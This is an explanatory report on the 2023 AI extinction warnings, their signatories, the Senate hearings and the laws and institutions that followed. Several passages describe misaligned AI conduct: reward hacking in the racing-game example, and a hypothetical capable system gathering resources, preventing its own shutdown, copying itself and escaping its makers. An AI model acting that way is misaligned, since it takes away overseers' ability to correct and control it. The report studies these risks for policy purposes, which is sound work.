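# The 2023 AI extinction warnings and the policy that followed

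## The warnings of 2023 and what they asked for

In the spring of 2023, tens of thousands of people, including some of the best-known researchers in the field and the heads of several companies, signed public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the signatures were on two texts, each published by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), dated 22 March, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) followed on 30 May. It is a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

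Over the next two years, governments passed laws, set aside money and opened new offices to deal with advanced AI. Observers still disagree about how much of this came from the warnings, partly because the first warning made a long list of requests and the second made no specific ones.

### How AI could threaten extinction

The fear starts with how engineers build current systems. They choose a measurable goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, and let the program adjust billions of internal numbers until it scores well, rather than writing a chatbot's behaviour line by line. They see what goes in and what comes out, but understand little of what happens in between. *Why They're Worried*, by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), retells an exchange on this point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Sébastien Bubeck,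 who had led an early study of the language model GPT-4, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

The goal that engineers measure can also differ from what they want. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game. It drives in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and makes no progress on the course. Researchers call the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people intend the alignment problem. The argument that AI could cause extinction applies the same fault to a system far more capable than any person, one that can make long plans, write and run its own code and act through the internet. Such a system would have reason to gather money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any goal, and to stop people from switching it off. It could cause extinction without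 malice if its goal gave no weight to human survival. People could also use AI to do the damage themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for legislators, warned that AI could make chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheap enough for non-state groups. Competition makes both dangers worse, since a company that stops to check its system falls behind competitors that do not.

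Nobody can measure how likely this is. The brief cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, in which nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a long-run outcome as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but these are opinions about an event without precedent. Sceptics say the technology is far too immature to pose such a threat. Roose (2023) remarked in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that researchers who fear disruption on this scale sometimes stop short of explaining how it would happen. The dispute is about the middle steps of the argument: whether training produces lasting goals at all, and whether people would lose control of a system before they noticed that its goals were wrong.

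### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam in OpenAI's own tests. The release came during a commercial race. Struckman and Kupiec quote Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announcing in February that "a race starts today", and report that Google declared a "Code Red" and set up a faster review for new AI products. In the same months, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies building the most powerful systems cut back or closed their responsible AI teams.

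The pause letter is dated about a week after GPT-4's release, but most people heard of it on 29 March, when newspapers covered it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, the staff admitted that somebody had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended and that false names, some of them malicious, had got onto the list before anyone could check it. The staff had written the letter with advice from Russell, the heads of several AI nonprofits and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. Everyone else could only sign the finished text or decline.

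Counts of the signatures vary by date. Fortune (2023) gave more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, and in April it claimed more than 20,000 signatories in all. Its 5 May copy of the letter shows 27,565. Later that month, Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's count. Later accounts give somewhat more than 30,000. The total matters less than it seems because the institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

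Bengio and Russell headed the list of signatories. Other academics who signed included John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward). The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. Signatories from business included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator. Three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed, but the chief executives of the companies that would have had to pause did not.

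Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of it and said OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between training and release. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also denied that OpenAI was training a successor. If that was true, OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the letter's threshold, was not doing in April what the signatories wanted it to stop. Altman offered nothing that an outsider could verify, however, and made no promise about later training. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, did not sign because he doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned of extinction from AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

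Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks lies behind most current AI and who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, did not sign either. He had worked part-time at Google for a decade, and CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* reports that he confirmed on 1 May that he had left the week before. Newspapers first treated the departure as a protest against Google, and Hinton corrected them on Twitter the same day. In his post, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. In the near term he feared fake images that nobody could tell from real ones. In the longer term he saw a danger to humanity itself if AI systems learned to write and run code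 without human help. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he advised scientists to make sure they could control the technology before expanding it further.

Hinton was also among the first people to see the extinction statement. CNN (2023) reported that the idea of a short text came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge. Roose writes that the Center for AI Safety first showed a draft to a few prominent experts, and that it then reached the major laboratories, where employees began to sign. The 22-word statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to its short preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the list of names would let each of them see how many others shared that concern.

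More than 350 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety released it on 30 May, far fewer than had signed the pause letter. However, the centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and its signatories included people the Future of Life Institute had lacked. Among them were Altman, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard AI textbooks, executives from Microsoft and Google, AI professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Gates, who had not signed the pause letter, signed as well. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement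 was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced such worries only in private.

Nobody from Meta's leadership signed the second text. The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who led AI research there and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun is sceptical of the whole idea of extinction risk from AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes many debates with LeCun, a friend whose views on some of these issues are very different from his own. Meta also had a commercial stake, as The Decoder noted at the time, because its policy was to publish its models openly. CIO Dive found no signatory from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Musk and Wozniak, the public faces of the pause letter, were missing. So at first was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed that letter in March and told the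 US Senate in May that AI needed more regulation. Most of these people gave no reason, but the linguist Emily Bender, who had long rejected such appeals, said they drew attention away from the harm that companies were already doing.

### What the pause letter demanded

The first demand was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Research on smaller models and the use of products already on the market could continue.

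The signatories wanted the companies and independent experts to use the pause to write common safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials that sets a very high bar. The precedent cited in the letter's footnote is weaker. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". To support outside review, the drafters quoted OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replied that this point had come.

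"More powerful than GPT-4" was a vague boundary, as Altman's complaint suggests. In its FAQ page, the Future of Life Institute proposed measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, because most researchers regard it as a good proxy for what a model can do. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single elementary calculation. A rule of this type needs a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which it applies to a model. Neither the letter nor the FAQ page contains one, and it would have been hard to set, since OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. The institute had to rely on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had used about 700 per cent more than the next largest model. On that estimate, the rule could have been broken only by the handful of companies developing frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the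 highest capability of their time.

Alongside the pause, the letter lists seven things which AI developers and policymakers should work on together:

1. new and capable regulatory authorities that deal with AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, which help people to tell real from synthetic material and to trace leaked models;
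4. a robust system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. robust public funding for technical research on AI safety;
7. well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption from AI, especially to democracy.

The letter covers all of this in one long sentence, without specifying sums of money, penalties or particular countries. The institute conceded on the FAQ page that the seven items would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It saw the pause as a way to gather the political will for them.

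### The April brief

*Policymaking in the Pause* came out on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter. Its recommendations are addressed to governments and apply whether or not the companies paused. Like the letter, it has seven recommendations, but the two lists differ. The Future of Life Institute split the letter's watermarking item into two proposals, one on leaked models and one on synthetic content, and dropped the call for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

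The institute wanted to require independent auditors to certify an AI system before its release if it was general-purpose, if its training had used a large amount of computation, or if it was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The auditors would test for uses as a weapon and unethical behaviour, among other things, and would certify a system only after its developer had shown that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. The institute modelled this on the European Union's draft AI Act, which already required "conformity assessments" for high-risk systems. It contrasted this with the United States, where a voluntary framework published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, left organisations free to accept the risks that they created for others.

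The proposal on computing power is the most concrete of the seven and addresses the fear of losing control most directly. It rests on the argument that computation is easier to police than talent, data or algorithms, because officials can measure it and few firms make advanced chips. The institute therefore wanted governments to allow access to large amounts of computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres. Sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to know who their customers were, as banks do, and the chips' built-in software would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. The United States had required licences to export such chips to certain destinations since October 2022, but this did not restrict large training runs inside the country. Some Chinese firms got round the rule by renting computers abroad.

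The institute modelled its proposed agencies on a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek had published at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in December 2021. Such an agency would decide which systems to oversee, for instance by a compute threshold, order assessments of their impact, audit companies, and have the power to act on what it found. The institute added a duty to keep records of AI accidents. It also asked for strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems used in critical functions, which means that an injured person has to show that the product caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the use that led to the harm, the developer and the company that deployed the system could each be liable for all of it.

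In early March, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users, leaked onto the internet. To deal with such leaks, the institute proposed a legal duty to put a hidden mark in each model, so that the owner could recognise a stolen copy and sue. The earlier watermarking item had also covered synthetic content, and the institute expanded that part into a long consumer-protection programme: standards that would let an ordinary person tell whether a text or image came from a machine, laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, and a duty for AI advisers to put their clients' interests first. California had required some chatbots to identify themselves since 2019.

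The brief asked for "a significant increase" in public funding for research in three fields, but named no sum. The fields were alignment; robustness, meaning that a critical system works reliably in unexpected circumstances; and interpretability, the effort to understand a model's internal workings. To support the request, the institute compared the nearly 100 billion dollars of private investment in AI in 2022 with the roughly 100 people in the world who worked full-time on making AI safe, a figure it considered a lower bound. Its only numerical request was that if governments founded national AI laboratories, as advisers in Britain and the United States had proposed, at least 25 per cent of the resources should go to technical safety.

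The brief's recommendations also covered work that governments had begun before anyone signed the letter. The AI Act was in draft, Britain had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu had announced a bill for an AI commission in the United States. The institute itself described its recommendations as largely reflecting a broader consensus among policy experts. A government that later adopted one of them could have taken the idea from that consensus as easily as from the letter, so a match between the recommendations and later law is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

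### What the extinction statement left open

The extinction statement calls for reducing the risk to be a priority but names no measure, institution or deadline. Hendrycks left these out deliberately. He told Roose that the Center for AI Safety did not want a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message, and that a short sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or the remedies. The statement also gives no argument for its claim. A paper explaining why AI might be catastrophic came later, announced in the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*.

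In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, the Fortune columnist Meyer (2023) suspected that company chiefs also liked the short statement because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. He has a point about its effect, but the evidence about their motive is less clear, because some of the same people were asking for rules elsewhere. In the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had called for cooperation among the leading developers and for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman had also told a Senate subcommittee that month that government should intervene, and he favoured licences for the makers of the largest models. These were proposals by individual signatories, and the other 350 had not endorsed them.

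### What the signatories of the pause letter wanted

Struckman and Kupiec set out to learn what signatories agreed with in the text they had signed. Their study, written for an MIT course in the spring of 2023, was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory from MIT because a message from a colleague was likely to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. Twenty-one people gave interviews, and others answered written questions. The respondents came from five continents and included retired professors, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All the interviewees read and approved how the paper represents them.

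Hardly any of these signatories had signed expecting a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory really expected one. Several did not agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. According to the paper, a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, but worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He held that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind.

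The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed hoped the letter would draw attention, but they had different audiences in mind. Some wanted to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped in competition; the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said it would take regulators, not a thousand signatures, to make a difference. A third group wanted the public to take notice, and would have been content with that even if the moratorium failed. They agreed only in outline on a remedy. None would leave AI entirely to the free market, and many wanted limits on public access to the largest models. Vardi, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola and an anonymous respondent mentioned, with varying conviction, controls like those on nuclear and biological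 weapons.

The sample is small and lopsided, as the two students acknowledge. People who answer such an email are more willing to explain themselves than those who don't, MIT is overrepresented, and the paper doesn't cover the thousands who signed later. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, when the letter was famous and the pause had plainly not come, so signatories who remembered wanting publicity may have adjusted their memories to fit the outcome. Even so, the interviews make it hard to treat the list of names as a count of people who expected extinction. They also suggest that it is fairer to judge the letter by whether governments acted than by the pause, which never came.

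### How to count the results

Any such test needs a period, a definition of a result and some questions to ask about each result. The period runs from 22 March 2023, the date of the pause letter, to 30 May 2025, two years after the extinction statement. That is long enough for a parliament to pass a law and a finance ministry to draw up more than one annual budget, and short enough for a link to the warnings to remain plausible. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since it excludes a bill drafted inside the window but passed later, even if the warnings contributed more to it than to an older bill that passed in time.

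Three kinds of result count.

- A **binding measure** is a rule in force whose breach can cost a company a penalty. A public promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce is a voluntary commitment, and does not qualify, however solemn the ceremony.
- **Public money** means funds that a government has committed to the safety or oversight of advanced AI. A minister's announcement is a reason to look in the budget and no substitute for it.
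- An **institution** is a new public body with staff and a task. The typical case is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate.

Three questions apply to each result. The first is whether somebody had already proposed, drafted or funded it before 22 March 2023. The EU's AI Act was plainly under way by then. The warnings cannot have started a measure like that, but they may have sped it up or changed its content, so an article that lawmakers added after the letter has to be assessed separately.

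Much of what the Future of Life Institute recommended in April 2023 does not address extreme risk, meaning mass death or the loss of human control over AI. Requiring a chatbot to disclose what it is protects consumers but would do nothing against a system that escapes its makers. A compute threshold or a test for help with biological weapons is at least aimed at the danger in the extinction statement. Some measures are harder to classify. Liability law, for instance, could make a developer more careful about every kind of harm, but it works through lawsuits after the event, which would be impossible after an extinction.

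Is the measure still in place in late 2026? Governments change, and a measure that rests on one leader's signature is easier to undo than a statute. A repeal is easy to date, but it is harder to judge an office that has kept its staff and changed its name or task. Such an office is still in place if it does the work it was founded to do.

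## Hearings and speeches: how politicians took up the warnings

The United States Senate held a hearing on rules for AI between the two warnings and another after both. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before it on 25 July. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the July session was the committee's fifth on AI that year. The senators asked for proposals they could turn into law, and the witnesses gave more detail than either warning had.

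### The hearing of 16 May

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and that a program trained on his floor speeches had read in a clone of his voice. He then said that Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media and now had the same choice about AI. Many of his colleagues made the same comparison, and they asked mostly about harms they knew from social media: election lies, loss of privacy, danger to children and the power of a few large companies.

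Extinction came up early in the hearing, but only briefly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows Blumenthal reading Altman his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then observed that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

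Altman proposed licensing AI development. He described his proposal most fully when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

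Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that such a law would have to define what it covered. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, though the number would have to change, and would fall as programmers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. His examples were a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents.

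Altman's first example, persuasion, fits badly with his reply to Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat. She could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, and he replied that he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of mental work, and not for existing models. But he had already told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that the power of existing models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest worries, with an election only a year away. If the ability to persuade were enough to require a licence, GPT-4 might have needed one.

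Marcus wanted a process closer to the approval of medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it, and Marcus proposed a similar safety case for any AI product about to reach 100 million people. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. He also asked for public funding for research on trustworthy AI and suggested a neutral international body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as his precedent. He thought the United States could lead because it had power over the companies and because few advanced chips were available.

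Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. A company that used AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its effects and disclose them, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether the country needed an agency for AI. She said she didn't think so, which he found hard to understand because he considered AI perhaps the most transformative technology ever. She later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, so IBM's opposition was less firm than it had sounded.

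Hirono had found a weakness in IBM's position. A rule based on uses is hard to apply to a product with no fixed use, such as a chatbot that can write a joke or help with election fraud. The same problem applies to extreme risks, because a developer may not know that a general-purpose model can help with a weapon until somebody tries. A licence for the model itself would at least require the company to check before release.

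Graham was the most enthusiastic about licensing, which he compared to the permits for nuclear power plants. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had already sponsored a bill for a digital commission in the House, and said that Congress could not keep up with technology without one. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was more cautious. He warned that the companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He doubted that government could respond quickly or expertly enough.

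The pause letter came up only near the end, when Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported a six-month moratorium. None did without qualification. Marcus, a signatory, replied that Hawley had overstated what the letter asked for. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and had signed to draw attention to the problem. Other signatories had said similar things to Struckman and Kupiec in interviews. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

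Altman said the letter was wrong to focus on dates rather than on the tests a model had to pass. He also repeated under oath his April denial that OpenAI was training a successor to GPT-4, and added that it had no plans to start in the next six months, the length of the proposed pause. Blumenthal feared that adversaries would move ahead during a pause, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing."

### Would a licence protect the companies that already lead?

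An applicant for a licence has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers. OpenAI could afford that but a start-up or a university laboratory might not be able to, so Altman was asking for a rule that could keep competitors out of his own market. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman himself warned of requirements that a company like his could meet and a smaller one could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. He said the public would see the appearance of control while the rules mainly kept "the little players" out.

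Altman replied that the threshold should put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, would work under lighter rules. He also told Booker that few companies would be able to train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. On this view, a licence adds little to the existing barrier of cost, and a government can watch a few companies more easily than many.

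The reply works for a small firm that is content to stay small. It does much less for a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI. That company would have to cross the threshold, and would need the licence just as it became a serious competitor. Altman expected a compute threshold to fall, which would make the problem worse by bringing in smaller firms. Still, a rule that exempted every challenger would be useless against a dangerous model built by one of them. Anyone who believes in the extreme risk has to accept that the remedy will give incumbents some protection, much as Graham accepted that nobody builds a nuclear plant without permission.

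The threshold does not address regulatory capture. Kennedy asked whether qualified people existed to run the scheme, and Altman offered to send recommendations, which was helpful but meant that a company the scheme would regulate would be suggesting its own regulators. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed a different check, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Under his proposal, Congress would give anyone harmed by generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, the right to sue the company in federal court. Marcus thought this too slow, since a lawsuit can take a decade, but wanted to keep it as one tool among several.

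None of this shows why Altman wanted a licence. Fortune reported that day that he and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they saw as heavy-handed. One would expect that position both from people who were worried and from people who were protecting a lead. Altman did accept that an agency should be able to put OpenAI out of business by withdrawing its licence. Blumenthal, who had heard many industries praise regulation and then oppose every specific rule, thought the willingness to be regulated was genuine this time.

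### The hearing of 25 July

By July Blumenthal was speaking of "potentially even human extinction" in his opening remarks at a hearing, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He noted that many experts besides the day's witnesses had mentioned an existential threat. He had now concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, which should also fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. He wanted licences for companies doing high-risk work, outside testing, and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. Seven companies had made promises at the White House the week before, which he called unspecific and unenforceable. Five senators attended the hearing, down from thirteen in May.

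Amodei concentrated on biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that cannot be found in textbooks or on Google, which keeps most people from trying. According to Amodei, the AI tools of 2023 could already fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. By straightforward extrapolation, he expected a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them within two or three years. He was describing his own company's research, and early results are a weak basis for predicting a date, but his was the most specific account of extreme harm that either panel gave.

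Dario Amodei asked Congress for three things: secure supply chains for chips and models, mandatory safety tests before new models are released, and funding for the science of testing. He cared most about the funding because, he said, nobody could yet reliably find all the bad behaviour in a model before releasing it, and without good measurement any regulator's approval would be "a rubber stamp". Unlike Altman, he did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as Congress acted soon. He named 2025 and 2026 as the target years.

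Bengio too asked for licences, with standard duties to evaluate systems and allow independent audits. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could arrive within years or decades, rather than the decades or centuries they had previously expected. He wanted governments to spend as much on safety as the world spent on making AI more capable. Because some people would ignore any rule, he also proposed a group of secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. These would be spread across several allied democracies in case one stopped being democratic. By his calculations, good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but he mentioned the figure only in passing and did not show how he had reached it.

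Russell's concern in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) was how people can keep power for ever over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He supported an agency and licences, and also proposed that legislators list things no system may do, such as breaking into other computers, copying itself or helping terrorists to build biological weapons. A system that broke into computers or copied itself would have to be switched off. A company whose product broke any of the rules would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the violation would not happen again.

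Russell's argument for the recall was financial. He had seen estimates that roughly 10 billion dollars a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. No agency could match that, but a company that stood to lose its product would spend its own money on understanding how the product worked. However, a recall comes only after a violation. That works for a chatbot that defames somebody, but a system able to resist its makers might do its worst damage before anyone could withdraw it. Amodei also wanted recalls, but as a backstop in case tests wrongly passed a model.

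Bengio and Amodei also raised the problem of openly published models. Licensing handles these badly because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Bengio, who had championed open-source software throughout his career, now wanted governments to stop further releases of the largest models. Amodei saw little danger in the open models published so far but a good deal in future ones. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about the release of LLaMA. Blumenthal also mentioned that a group had already adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

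The senators otherwise kept to their own subjects. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. He also asked whether Congress would do anything, saying that in his time in the Senate there had been much talk about the large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on a meaningful law. The same day, Aguirre (2023), writing for the publisher of the pause letter in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, implored Congress to regulate advanced systems "before they cause irreparable damage".

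### What Congress did with the proposals

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law on 8 September 2023. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The senators adopted Altman's main idea, but gave GPT-4 as their example of a model that would need a licence. GPT-4 was already on sale, and Altman had meant to leave it out. To address the worry about capture, the body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, and injured people could sue.

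The licensing plan never reached a vote in either chamber. A smaller bill by the same two senators reached the Senate floor. It would have made clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover generative AI. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

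Chuck Schumer, who led the Democratic majority and so had most say over which bills came to the floor, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. At these private meetings, company heads, academics, trade unionists and campaigners talked to senators. Voters could not hear what the guests proposed or which senators disagreed. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first forum. The eighth, a half-day meeting on 6 December, dealt with the fear behind the extinction statement and was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Hawley complained that Schumer was inviting the largest companies to advise Congress on their own regulation.

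Schumer, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They called for at least 32 billion dollars a year for AI research outside defence, mainly for innovation. The figure came from a national commission that reported in 2021, two years before the warnings, and Congress did not appropriate the money. On extreme risk, the senators encouraged committees to support better testing and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. They did not propose licensing or a new regulator.

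In the two-year window Congress passed no law that required a company to license, test or report a frontier model, but it put AI provisions into the annual defence acts. One, in the act of December 2024, states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision addresses the catastrophic danger Blumenthal had raised in July 2023, but it instructs the armed forces, and no company can be fined under it.

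In the period this report covers, Congress passed one AI law that applied to companies and the public, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made by AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Platforms had a year to set up their procedures. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and only two members of the House voted against it. Its supporters had advantages that advocates of licensing lacked. Real victims could testify, the First Lady supported them, and the duty to remove images falls on websites, so no developer had to change how it trained a model.

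Three days after the signing, however, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The ban would have blocked many state rules when Congress had passed no general federal AI law to replace them.

### What leaders said elsewhere

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement. When reporters asked him about the statement, he repeated its comparison, saying that people would be concerned by reports of existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted them to know "the government is looking very carefully at this". In early June he said that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

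António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July. He named neither text, but told the council that the technology's creators had themselves warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which only the member states could create. On his own authority, he was setting up an advisory board to report on options for governing AI by the end of the year. He also repeated his call, part of an older UN campaign, for a treaty by 2026 against weapons that kill without human control.

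In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement and said that hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts had signed it. Her proposals were milder than the statement. She called for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and urged the Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The new decision in the speech was to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, which helps firms build models but does not restrain them.

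Sunak returned to the subject at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before his summit at Bletchley Park. He too quoted the extinction statement in full, and he raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". Of the leaders who cited a warning, only he announced a new institution in the same speech, an AI safety institute for Britain. He declined to legislate yet, saying, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

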